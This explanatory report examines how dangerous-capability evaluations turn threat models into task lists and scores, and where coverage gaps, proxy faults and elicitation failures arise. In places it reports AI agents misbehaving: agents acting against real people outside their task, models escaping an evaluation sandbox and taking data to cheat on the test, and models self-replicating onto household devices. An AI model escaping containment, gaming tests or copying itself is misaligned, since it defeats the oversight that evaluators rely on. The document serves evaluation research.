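# Coverage gaps in dangerous-capability evaluations built from lists of tasks

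## How a dangerous capability becomes a list of tasks and a score

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause or enable large-scale harm, such as carrying out a full attack on a computer network. Most of these evaluations cover a few fields. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model does by itself.

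Dangerous-capability evaluations measure a model's abilities rather than the harm it causes. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for building such evaluations, leaves realised harm out of its definition because harm also depends on where the model runs, what its user intends and what filters screen its output. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, defines a skill as dangerous only when it materially weakens an existing barrier to a credible route to harm.

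Evaluators cannot test a model by letting it attack a real hospital or make a real pathogen. Instead, they usually split the capability into a list of subskills, test each one in a safe setting and combine the results into a score. If they leave a necessary skill off the list, the score does not reflect how good or bad the model is at that skill.

### Who runs the evaluations, and what depends on them

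Model developers run these evaluations before release, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent organisations such as METR run their own. Running the evaluations also carries risks. During one AISI cyber evaluation, AI agents (models with tools that let them act on a computer over many steps) took sustained action against real people, outside the scope of their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It tightened its security before resuming most evaluations around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

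The results help developers make decisions about release. Several developers have published safety frameworks that name, in advance, capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, and the evaluations help them judge whether a new model has any of these. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it kept the biological safeguards of an earlier release.

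Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. That argument is sound only if those weaknesses block the harm and the tests could find anything else that might enable it.

Safeguards in turn determine who can use which version of a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of one underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations in those fields must apply for Mythos.

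### From threat model to score

An evaluation of this kind begins with a *threat model*, a description of who or what could cause the harm, by which routes, and what the AI would contribute. One example is a criminal group with ordinary technical skills using an AI model to steal a company's data. The actor matters as much as the model because the AI's contribution depends on what the actor already has. CSIS compares the actor's existing resources to a partly built ladder, with AI supplying some of the missing rungs. A model that can explain a procedure adds little for a state laboratory that already knows it or for a novice who has no laboratory, but it might be exactly what a group with a laboratory needs if it doesn't know the procedure.

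A *pathway* is one complete sequence of steps that leads to the harm, and a threat model may contain several. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had broken out of their isolated environment. According to CSIS, the models exploited an unknown vulnerability, gained higher privileges, moved across systems and took information from another company, Hugging Face, that helped them cheat on the test. Each of those steps is a *component*, meaning a step or subskill that the pathway needs. The *bottleneck* is the component that most limits success.

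The *task suite* is the set of tests that evaluators build to measure the listed components. It might contain forty exercises on practice machines, some about finding flaws and some about gaining privileges. *Elicitation* covers the prompting, tools, computing budget and training that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance, such as giving it a command line and ten attempts instead of one. An *aggregate score* combines the results into a single number, so a model that passes thirty of the forty exercises scores 75 per cent.

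A *threshold* is the level of capability at which a developer has committed to act. Thresholds such as CB-1 describe what a person could do with the model's help, but tests produce percentages, so someone has to decide which percentage corresponds to which real ability. The Frontier Model Forum considers this one of the hardest parts of the work. A common approach is to use human experts' score on the same test as the cut-off, on the assumption that a model scoring well below it cannot stand in for an expert.

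Evaluations differ in how much they rely on a list of components. Sometimes developers only compare a new model with an older one they have already judged safe, using general benchmarks. At the other extreme, they run an *end-to-end test*, which covers a whole pathway, or a long stretch of it, in one run. Such tests depend less on guessing the bottlenecks correctly, but they cost far more. Developers may use several kinds of evaluation on one model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has separate parts on threat modelling, assessment against capability levels, additional fixed tests, and testing by outsiders.

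### An early case: autonomous replication in 2023

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, from the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team (later METR), was one of the first published attempts to turn a dangerous capability into a list of tasks. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) studied what they called autonomous replication and adaptation, an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles without human control. They worried that once a system could do this, nobody could easily put a limit on what thousands of copies might achieve over years.

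Their definition required the system to be able to do four things: make money; turn money or other resources into computing power; install its own weights and scaffolding on new machines and improve itself; and notice when a strategy fails and try another. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and scaffolding is the program that prompts the model and executes its actions.

The team then wrote twelve tasks. The easiest were finding a password in a file system, listing the day's most-read BBC articles and looking up a vote count on Wikipedia. Others were setting up a Bitcoin wallet, making a phone call through an online service, counting the dogs in a picture and identifying a company's new employees. Four involved AI systems: installing an open model on a rented server, writing a language model agent, making an agent restart automatically, and retraining a model to handle longer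 texts. The last was a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part, with staff intercepting every email. Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks they thought were easier than real replication, so that any system capable of replicating would very probably pass most or all of them.

Four agents, three built on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, attempted each task once. They completed only the easiest tasks. On harder ones they often made plausible plans and carried out many single steps, but failed to recover when something went wrong. In the phishing task, one agent took more than a hundred actions, but it researched a different person with the same name, produced an unconvincing login page and got stuck while signing up for web hosting. Another agent, told to make sure its own program always restarted, tested its work with a command that would have shut the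 agent down if the real program had been on that machine. The team concluded that these agents were far from capable of autonomous replication.

The researchers acknowledged several limits to that conclusion. They deliberately left out the ability to escape a developer's control because they wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful if someone stole the model's weights. For most tasks they gave the agents working account credentials, although agents often failed when they had to open accounts themselves. They did not fine-tune the models (train them further for a purpose), and they warned that their results did not set an upper limit on what better scaffolding, fine-tuning or larger models might achieve. Comparing the twelve tasks with the four parts of the definition shows further omissions.

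| Part of the definition | Nearest tasks | What no task covered |
|---|---|---|
| Make money | Bitcoin wallet; phishing | Earning any money |
| Obtain computing power | Open model on a rented server | Getting the server account, which the evaluators supplied |
| Install and improve itself | Open model on a rented server; writing an agent; automatic restart; longer texts | Installing the agent's own weights |
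| Notice failure and change course | None devoted to it, though harder tasks required it | A separate measure of the skill |

These omissions don't undermine the conclusion about the 2023 agents, because those agents failed tasks much easier than what the dangerous capability would require in practice. The omissions would have mattered if the agents had passed.

The capability has since advanced. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic on whether models could spread across poorly secured household devices. To show that the hardware suffices, the team bought fifteen cheap Android TV boxes and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them at less than half a token (a word or piece of a word) per second (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*).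 Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer can already complete many of the separate steps, but make mistakes when joining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open model, and stronger models replicate from start to finish in simplified tests that, among other things, made the hacking step easy.

A model that spreads in this way takes its computing power from other people's devices, so it does not need to earn money or rent a server. None of the twelve tasks from 2023 involved breaking into a device. An evaluator who reused that list today could therefore find that a model is bad at handling wallets, phone calls and cloud accounts, but learn almost nothing about whether it could spread this way.

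### Three faults that look alike

A score can mislead because of a flaw in the list of tasks, in a single task or in how the evaluators ran the model. These flaws are easy to confuse because each can produce the same misleading score.

A *coverage gap* is any difference between what the dangerous capability requires and what the task suite tests. It may be a *missing component*, a step that a known pathway requires but no task tests, as earning money was in 2023. It may be a *missing pathway*, a complete route to the harm that the threat model does not contain. It may also be an untested *interaction*, an effect that appears only when components are used together. For example, the phishing agent based its email on research about the wrong person. If the evaluators had tested email-writing separately and supplied correct notes, that error would not have affected the email.

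Working more carefully on the listed tasks does not close a coverage gap. In *FUSE*, coverage of a field "depends entirely on the modules supplied" by whoever uses the framework. A safety claim based on a list therefore also needs an argument that the list is complete enough. In its section on misaligned models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a separate numbered claim that the threat modelling is sufficient, alongside the claims about the models.

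In a *proxy fault*, the step is on the list, but the task that represents it is a poor stand-in. For example, installing a small open model on a server may be much easier than installing a much larger one. Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that spotting errors planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that a model can help someone work out why an experiment failed. Stand-ins are unavoidable where the real task would be dangerous. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of a simulated laboratory test that used three harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones.

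A stand-in is faulty when performance on it does not track performance on the real step, which is hard to check when nobody is allowed to run the real step. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes an indirect check. Researchers would first show that a stand-in predicts performance on similar but distinct safe tasks, explaining more than a quarter of the variation in new data (an out-of-sample R² above 0.25), before extending the finding to dissimilar tasks. This threshold is modest, since a stand-in could meet it and leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained.

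An *elicitation failure* occurs when evaluators don't get the model's best performance, even though the list and the tasks may both be good. In a possible example, Kinniment and colleagues found that the released version of GPT-4 completed three more of the twelve tasks than a pre-release version with the same scaffolding. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model in between to be more helpful and less harmful, without aiming to make it better at replication. Each agent had one run per task, so chance may explain some of the difference. Refusals can also lower a score. In the phishing run, the agent refused ten times, and staff rewrote each refusal so that the test would measure ability rather than willingness. Developers now often keep versions of a model with reduced safety training for this purpose.

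A driving test can have all three faults. It has a coverage gap if the examiner never takes candidates onto a motorway. It has a proxy fault if it uses parking between plastic cones to stand in for parking on a crowded street, and people who can do the first often fail at the second. It has an elicitation failure if a good driver fails because the car is unfamiliar and the seat is too far back. The remedy for a coverage gap is to add a task, for a proxy fault to replace the task, and for an elicitation failure to run the same task again under better conditions.

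### Two directions of error

A score can make a model look closer to a dangerous capability than it is if the list includes many tasks the model does well but omits the one it cannot do. Suppose a restaurant tests applicants for head chef on knife work, recipes and hygiene, but not on getting forty meals out at the same time. An applicant may score 95 per cent and still be unable to run the kitchen. A developer misled by such a score may impose safeguards that block legitimate research, or use scarce expert time on the wrong model.

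A score can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. A homeowner who tests only the front door lock will conclude that a burglar who cannot pick locks cannot get in, even if the kitchen window is open. A task list that omits a pathway to harm causes the same error. Poor elicitation does too, because a badly run test usually hides ability.

A flawed proxy task can overstate or understate a model's capability. Batalis points out that naming the capital of Laos from memory is different from picking it out of four options, so a multiple-choice test may overstate the ability of a model that would have to recall the answer in real use. A proxy task with awkward software or an artificial time limit may understate a model's ability.

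The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to send too many models on for closer assessment, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. Caution about scores near the threshold helps with small measurement errors, but it helps much less when the task list omits an entire route to harm, because the score may then be far from the threshold. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out within one suite, so a score that agrees with expert opinion doesn't prove that the list is sound.

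## How threat models are broken down into tasks

Evaluators settle much of what a task suite will leave out before they write any tasks. They first choose a harm, an actor and a setting, and each choice makes some skills matter less. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in four steps, starting with a decision and ending with a threshold. The paper comes from Pattern Labs, a company that builds security tests for AI models, and uses an insider attack as its example throughout.

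### An insider attack, step by step

The process begins with the decision the results will inform. In the example, a decision maker must allow or block the release of an AI system that might help software developers with no cybersecurity expertise attack critical infrastructure. The decision maker cares only about the coming year and infrastructure in one jurisdiction, which rules out some tests. If the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, for instance, no scenario about attacking one is needed.

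Evaluators then describe the threat model and turn it into a *risk scenario*, a concrete case with details such as the type of target and the time frame. The threat model "AI lets people without security training build advanced attack tools" could become a scenario in which a developer uses a language model to write ransomware and sells it to several criminals. In the running example, Gekker and colleagues at this step consider only insiders, meaning developers who attack the organisations they work for, because the decision maker is not concerned with outside attackers.

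The next step removes the most skills. An attack may need dozens, but Gekker and colleagues recommend concentrating on *critical capabilities*, those that would make a critical difference to an attacker's ability to cause harm. These are usually bottlenecks (the hardest parts of the work) or skills that allow attacks on a much larger scale. This step excludes general programming and basic knowledge of the infrastructure because the insider has some of both. It also excludes external reconnaissance (researching a target from outside) because the insider knows the target and would probably act from within its network. That leaves lateral movement, the ability to get from one machine to others on the same network while still being able to run malicious code.

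Finally, evaluators set a threshold, which should be convenient to measure, closely tied to the threat, and clear enough for experts to agree whether a model has crossed it. In the example, a model crosses the threshold if it can write code that spreads through a network and causes damage 10 per cent of the time. Gekker and colleagues first consider requiring that standard security software fail to notice the attack, but their final threshold makes testing against security products optional.

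Each of these omissions makes sense for an insider, but an outsider would have to learn about the power company's network and get into it, which the list doesn't cover. An AI agent acting alone would also need the programming skill and infrastructure knowledge that the employee was supposed to supply. A task suite can therefore be complete for one risk scenario and have large gaps for another. Anyone who reuses the suite, or quotes its score without the scenario, may overlook those gaps.

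Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators often cannot define every threat model in advance, and they advise revising the threat models while building the suite. They also recommend varying the types of software flaw, the attack settings and the programming languages, because models may improve faster in some than in others. Coverage also depends on how finely evaluators divide a capability. Finding software flaws could count as one capability or as a separate capability for each type of flaw. An evaluator who counts it as one can treat it as covered after including a few tasks about a single type. Gekker and colleagues ask, but do not answer, how many similar challenges a model must fail before evaluators can conclude that it cannot find other flaws of that type.

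### Choosing tasks from recorded attacks

In the insider example, evaluators rely on their own judgement about which skills matter. A team at Google DeepMind tried to base that judgement on data. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of investigated breaches. From these they chose seven types of attack, preferring those that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

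- phishing, which tricks people into giving access
- malware, such as ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a service until it fails
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which abuses a website's connection to its database
- zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that nobody has yet disclosed
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious scripts in web pages

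The team divided each attack into seven phases, using a standard model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. An attacker researches the target (reconnaissance), prepares the tools (weaponisation), gets them to the target (delivery), uses a flaw (exploitation), secures a lasting foothold (installation), controls the compromised machines remotely (command and control) and steals or destroys something (actions on objectives).

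Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of AI in this field is that it could greatly reduce the resources needed for demanding phases of an attack, so they needed to know which phases those are. They selected thirteen damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds, and asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to assess two each. For each phase, the experts estimated the days of work and the direct costs of repeating it for a Google security specialist of median skill without AI tools. The team defined a bottleneck as any phase that took at least 10 per cent of an attack's estimated resources.

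| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the bottlenecks with 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs. Each requires the model to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by exploiting a flaw, avoiding detection or working its way through a simulated network. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, limited to 30 commands per challenge, solved 11. It solved both of the trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

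That model is now several generations old, so its total matters less than the pattern across skills. It succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at operational security, which includes avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible. The rates were 30 per cent for developing malware, 11 per cent for gathering information and 6 per cent for exploiting vulnerabilities. Yet most existing tests concentrate on exploitation. Rodriguez and colleagues found that cyber evaluations often overlooked reconnaissance, evasion (avoiding detection) and persistence (keeping access once inside), even though AI showed significant potential in all three. An evaluator who tested only exploitation would have measured only this model's weakest skill. Part of the difference in success rates may come from the tasks, since the team suspects the operational security challenges depended less on long sequences of exact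 commands.

The published lists of bottlenecks for the DeepMind suite cover six of the seven attack types and leave out cross-site scripting. Phishing is one of the seven, but the published table of representative techniques includes none that involves deceiving a person.

### What past attacks leave out

Recorded attacks keep a task list close to what attackers really do, but they are mostly attacks that were worth a human's time. For example, human crews would rarely attempt an attack that required reading a million private messages to find one useful detail, though a language model can read them cheaply. Such an attack would hardly appear in the records, so an evaluator who weights tasks by how common each technique is would give it almost no weight. The attacks that AI makes much easier may therefore be the ones with the least history. A list based only on past incidents would also omit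 an AI model that copies itself across household devices, the route that Anthropic tested in 2026, until somebody recorded a case.

The records are also selective. Breach investigators see only attacks that somebody noticed, so the records probably under-represent the stealthiest attacks and the evasion skills behind them. Part of the data on AI use comes from how known hacking groups used Google's Gemini models. People tend to stop asking a model for help it cannot give, so logs of how attackers used one generation of models are weak evidence of how they would use the next.

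The cost estimates have a related weakness because they describe attacks carried out without AI tools. Suppose that the average shares in the table described one typical attack, and that AI cut the cost of weaponisation by 90 per cent. Weaponisation would fall from 36 per cent of the total to about 5 per cent. Exploitation would rise from just under 10 per cent to about 14, and delivery from 8 per cent to about 12. Both would now count as bottlenecks, and a suite built on the original shares could omit them.

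The resources an attack phase takes can also be a poor guide to where AI would help. Installation, the phase in which attackers secure lasting access, was a bottleneck in only two of the thirteen attacks and took about 3 per cent of the resources. An evaluator who ranked phases by resources would test it last, even though persistence, which belongs largely to that phase, is one of the skills that Rodriguez and colleagues say existing tests wrongly neglect.

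Rodriguez and colleagues compare their set of attacks to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. Statisticians have to revise that basket because shoppers switch to whatever has become cheaper, and attackers will probably switch too. Rodriguez and colleagues expect this and plan to keep updating the attack types and bottlenecks. Updates will help with gradual changes in crime, but much less with a new kind of attack that does great damage the first time, because it enters the records only after the damage is done.

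### Starting from a classification of threats

In biology, evaluators have far fewer past attacks to draw on, but they can instead start by classifying threats. The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework (Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) organises biological threats into categories, tasks within each category, and queries, which are the questions evaluators ask the model. According to *BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026), the framework also accounts for the attacker's level of skill and what an operation would require.

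Opening a bakery is a harmless example of how such a scheme works. One category might be premises, a task within it might be installing an oven safely, and a query for that task might be "How much ventilation does this oven need?" Because every query belongs to a task and every task to a category, a reviewer can see why each query is there. Leaving out one query reduces the evidence about a task, leaving out a task can leave a component of the work untested, and leaving out a category can leave a whole stage untested.

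A classification, unlike a list of incidents, can include a threat that has never occurred, as long as someone has thought of it. Provatas and colleagues also object that the biothreat scheme centres on tasks and does not describe how misuse would progress from one stage to the next. This matters for coverage because even a well-filled set of categories may not show which tasks, in what order, would make up a complete pathway. The attack chains in the DeepMind framework do set out the order of the steps, but only for attacks that people have already carried out.

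### How much existing benchmarks cover

However evaluators draw up a list, they can compare it with existing tests. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) did this for the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act, which names 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models should consider when they assess risk. The study collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge which of the 22 categories each question tests. The model agreed closely with human experts on a sample of 597 questions (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies).

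A question can count towards several categories. The table shows the three largest totals, three of the smallest, and all five categories with no questions.

| Category in the EU code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
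| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication, self-improvement or changing its own implementation | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI systems | 0 |

Some of the larger totals overstate the coverage. The judge assigned 9,502 questions to processing images, sound and other media, but most are plain text that only mentions something visual, as when a geometry problem describes a diagram. When Prandi and colleagues grouped the categories into broad risks, loss of control over AI systems received 844 questions. Of these, 813 came from the category on misalignment with human values. They mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, so a model could answer them all correctly and still act against its users' intentions.

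Tests for self-replication do exist despite these zeros. Kinniment and colleagues wrote twelve tasks about it in 2023. Prandi and colleagues covered only six widely used, general benchmarks, and they acknowledge that developers also commission specialised tests, which are often confidential. Their count does show that a developer cannot support a claim about loss of control with scores on these six benchmarks, however many questions they contain. Such an audit also misses anything missing from the list it uses as a standard. If the EU code had left out collusion between AI systems, the table would have had no row for it, so the zero would not have appeared.

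### What developers promise to look for

Coverage can also be checked in the safety frameworks that developers publish. SaferAI, an organisation that rates how developers manage risk, graded twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria include whether a developer explains how a model's abilities could lead to harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave Meta 41 per cent for this kind of risk modelling, xAI 31 per cent, and the other ten developers between 4 and 29 per cent. Meta earned its score by giving threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome it names, and xAI by identifying five concrete steps in biological and chemical weapon design.

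Frameworks scored even lower on finding risks that no one has listed yet. None scored above 10 per cent on committing to a process for identifying new types of risk, or on feeding discoveries from open-ended testing back into its risk models. Developers also rarely explain why they leave a risk out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10 per cent on that criterion.

These grades measure written commitments, and actual practice may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI, which came second for risk modelling, released Grok 4 without the documentation its framework had promised. They also describe their standard as aspirational, and the highest overall score was only 34 per cent. Still, if a developer has never written down its pathways to harm, outsiders cannot check whether its tests cover them.

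Anthropic once promised something close to a check on completeness. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which Stelling and colleagues graded, required the company to make a compelling case, for every model that needed comprehensive testing, that it had "mapped the most likely and consequential threat models". In effect, Anthropic had the burden of arguing that it was leaving no substantial threat model untested. Good results on the existing tests would not have been enough without an argument that those tests addressed the right dangers.

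Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 8, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Each report must give the criteria for choosing which threat models to assess, and must cover at least four:

- making known chemical or biological weapons
- developing new chemical or biological weapons
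- misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings
- automated research and development

For new weapons, Anthropic also commits to identifying the most concerning pathways. However, the policy no longer requires it to argue that no substantial threat model is missing. Explaining how it chose the items on a list is easier than defending the list as complete. Anthropic can still argue for completeness voluntarily, as it did for misaligned models in its 2026 *Risk Report*. Outside reviewers could also object to an omission, but the policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and contains significant redactions, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

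### Why an item stays off the list

Some items are missing from task lists because the danger has no precedent. Weighting tasks by past attacks excludes such dangers directly, and caution about weak evidence can exclude them too. In 2025, Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not consider the capability well enough understood. Stelling and colleagues report that the developer Cohere excluded autonomy and self-replication from its framework on the grounds that research on them was immature. Each decision is defensible, since a poorly understood risk is hard to test for. But it can perpetuate itself, because without tests the evidence stays too thin to justify testing. Structured hazard analysis, a family of methods engineers use to search for failures before they happen, is one way to find dangers that have no precedent.

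Evaluators know about other steps but have no safe way to test them. Gekker and colleagues mention evaluations that developers ran without internet access for safety reasons. Such a test cannot include searching the web for information about a target, which real attackers can do. Deceiving people is even harder to test, because the precautions around the 2023 phishing task would be difficult to repeat hundreds of times.

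Grading is a more ordinary obstacle. A program can check whether a model has found a flag, so skills that end in a flag are easy to test on a large scale. Keeping access to a network for several months has no such moment of success, and it can't be tested within a limit of 30 commands. Larger simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, can capture more of an attack but cost more to build and run. Gekker and colleagues recommend defining capabilities in ways that allow efficient evaluation, which is sensible for any single test but over time favours capabilities that are easy to measure. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions energy, robotics, weapons development and AI, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because that field is "more tractable to assess" than the others.

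Evaluators also omit steps that they judge not to be bottlenecks, such as reconnaissance in the insider example and any phase below 10 per cent in the DeepMind analysis. They have to leave some steps out to finish a suite. But whether a step is a bottleneck depends on who the attacker is and on how difficult or expensive the other steps are at the time, and both can change after the list is fixed. A step that is easy for people may also be hard for a model. For example, an employee can find the right person to call in another department without thinking about it, so a security expert might never list this as a skill, but an AI agent could get stuck on it.

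Finally, evaluators may miss a step because it belongs to a field they do not know. All ten experts in the DeepMind study were offensive security specialists from Google. They were well placed to estimate how much work it takes to break into a power company's network, but causing a long blackout also depends on how the grid responds when equipment fails, which is a question for electrical engineers. A biologist who lists the laboratory steps towards a weapon may overlook the difficulty of buying materials without attracting attention. Because these omissions are not deliberate, the evaluators' notes contain no reason for them that a reviewer could question.

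## What an average over components says about the whole

How much a missing component distorts a score depends on how the components combine. In an average, strength in one component makes up for weakness in another, as when a student fails geometry but still passes mathematics because of a high algebra score. But a pathway to harm usually has necessary steps, and if one of them fails, doing the others well achieves nothing.

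### Steps, alternative routes and retries

Suppose evaluators worry that a model could steal a company's data, and they list eight steps that the theft requires. In tests the model succeeds at each step in 90 per cent of attempts, so its average is 0.9. If success at one step is independent of success at the others, the chance P of completing the pathway is the product of the chances for its n steps:

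P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a task has eight steps and a model has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each, independently of the others, its chance of completing all eight is 0.43. So even if the list includes every step, a model that averages 0.9 per step fails the whole task more often than it succeeds.

Now suppose that the theft also needs two steps that the evaluators left out, such as persuading an employee to approve a login and staying unnoticed in the network for several weeks. If the model manages each of these 20 per cent of the time, its chance of completing the theft is 0.43 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about one in 58. The average over the list is still 0.9, and adding the two steps would lower it only to 0.76. An average therefore gives a weak step too little weight even when evaluators test it.

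An average over an incomplete list can also hide progress. If the list omits just one component, and the model succeeds at it with probability 0.2, the chance of completing the theft is 0.086. If the next model raises that probability to 0.9, the chance of completing the theft becomes 0.39, which is 4.5 times as high, but the aggregate score does not change because it excludes that component. Raising one of the listed components from 0.9 to 1 would increase the chance of completing the theft by only 11 per cent.

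Some benchmarks report both an average over steps and a success rate for whole tasks. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests AI agents on finding and organising information from the web, gives the fraction of steps that an agent got right and the fraction of tasks in which it got every step right. The gap between the two shows how much the average overstates the agent's success on whole tasks, but only for the steps that the benchmark grades.

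An attacker with several pathways needs only one of them to work. If the attacker tries all m pathways and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₘ)

Even if the evaluators discover the two missing steps, test them and correctly calculate 0.017 for the pathway, they could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model is unlikely to steal the data, because it may have a route they never considered. If the model could also get in through a supplier's account, and that route works half the time, the real chance is 0.51, about thirty times their estimate.

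Researchers have measured an error of this kind on harmless tasks. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed estimating an agent's chance of completing a difficult task by dividing it into ordered milestones, starting the agent at each one as if it had passed the earlier ones, and multiplying the success rates. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested this method on ten tasks involving programming, logic and mathematics by comparing its estimates with the results of 100 complete runs per task. When a run counted only if the agent passed every milestone in the prescribed order, the true success rate fell within the estimate's margin of error for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were too low, and the true rate fell outside the margin for seven tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute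 this to agents succeeding by routes outside the prescribed sequence, even though the tasks were chosen for their strong natural order.

Attackers can also try again. If each complete attempt is independent and succeeds with chance P, the chance of at least one success in r attempts is:

1 − (1 − P)ʳ

If each attempt has a 0.017 probability of success, ten attempts give a 16 per cent chance of at least one success and forty give 50 per cent. A low success rate may therefore offer little protection when attempts are cheap. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by the security company Irregular, recommends treating a challenge as practically solved at success rates as low as 1.7 per cent if the resulting cost is manageable. The expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds, so at 20 dollars an attempt the theft in the example would cost about 1,160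 dollars.

Attackers do better still if they don't have to start over after a failed step. Suppose they can try each of the ten steps up to ten times and keep all their progress. Their chance of getting past a weak step rises from 0.2 to 0.89, the strong steps become almost certain, and their chance of completing the pathway is 0.80. Ten attempts at the whole pathway, which also allow at most 100 tries at single steps, gave a chance of only 0.16.

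Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, derive the chance of completing a pathway of k steps when each try at a step has the same small chance p of success and the attacker has B tries in total. The chance is about Bpᵏ if every failure sends the attacker back to the start, and about (Bp)ᵏ/k! if the attacker keeps all progress. While success remains rare, a budget ten times as large makes a four-step pathway about ten times as likely to succeed in the first case and about ten thousand times as likely in the second. Real attacks fall somewhere in between, because a mistyped command barely sets the attacker back, but one that sets off an alarm may end the whole campaign.

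### When the steps are not independent

The product of the component scores is only one possible answer, because success at one step may be related to success at another. Without any assumption about how they are related, the most that evaluators can derive from the scores is a range, known as the Fréchet bounds after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

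If each of eight steps has a success rate of 0.9, the success rate for the whole task can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. In 100 attempts at the theft, each step would fail in ten. If every failure occurs in a different attempt, 80 attempts fail and 20 succeed. If the same ten attempts contain all the failures, 90 succeed. The eight component scores are the same in both cases.

More tests of each component would make the 0.9 estimates more precise but would not narrow this range. The range exists because we don't know how much the failures overlap, and evaluators can't observe that by testing each step separately. They need runs that pass through several steps, or independent evidence about what causes the failures. A missing component widens the range further because its success rate could be anything from zero to one, which lowers the bottom of the range to zero.

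Failures overlap when they have a common cause, such as an unusually well-defended target. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme example where a single hidden condition determines whether all the steps succeed or all fail. If the condition holds 20 per cent of the time, each of two steps has a success rate of 0.2, and so does the pathway that needs both. Multiplying the two steps' rates would give 0.04, a fifth of the pathway's actual rate.

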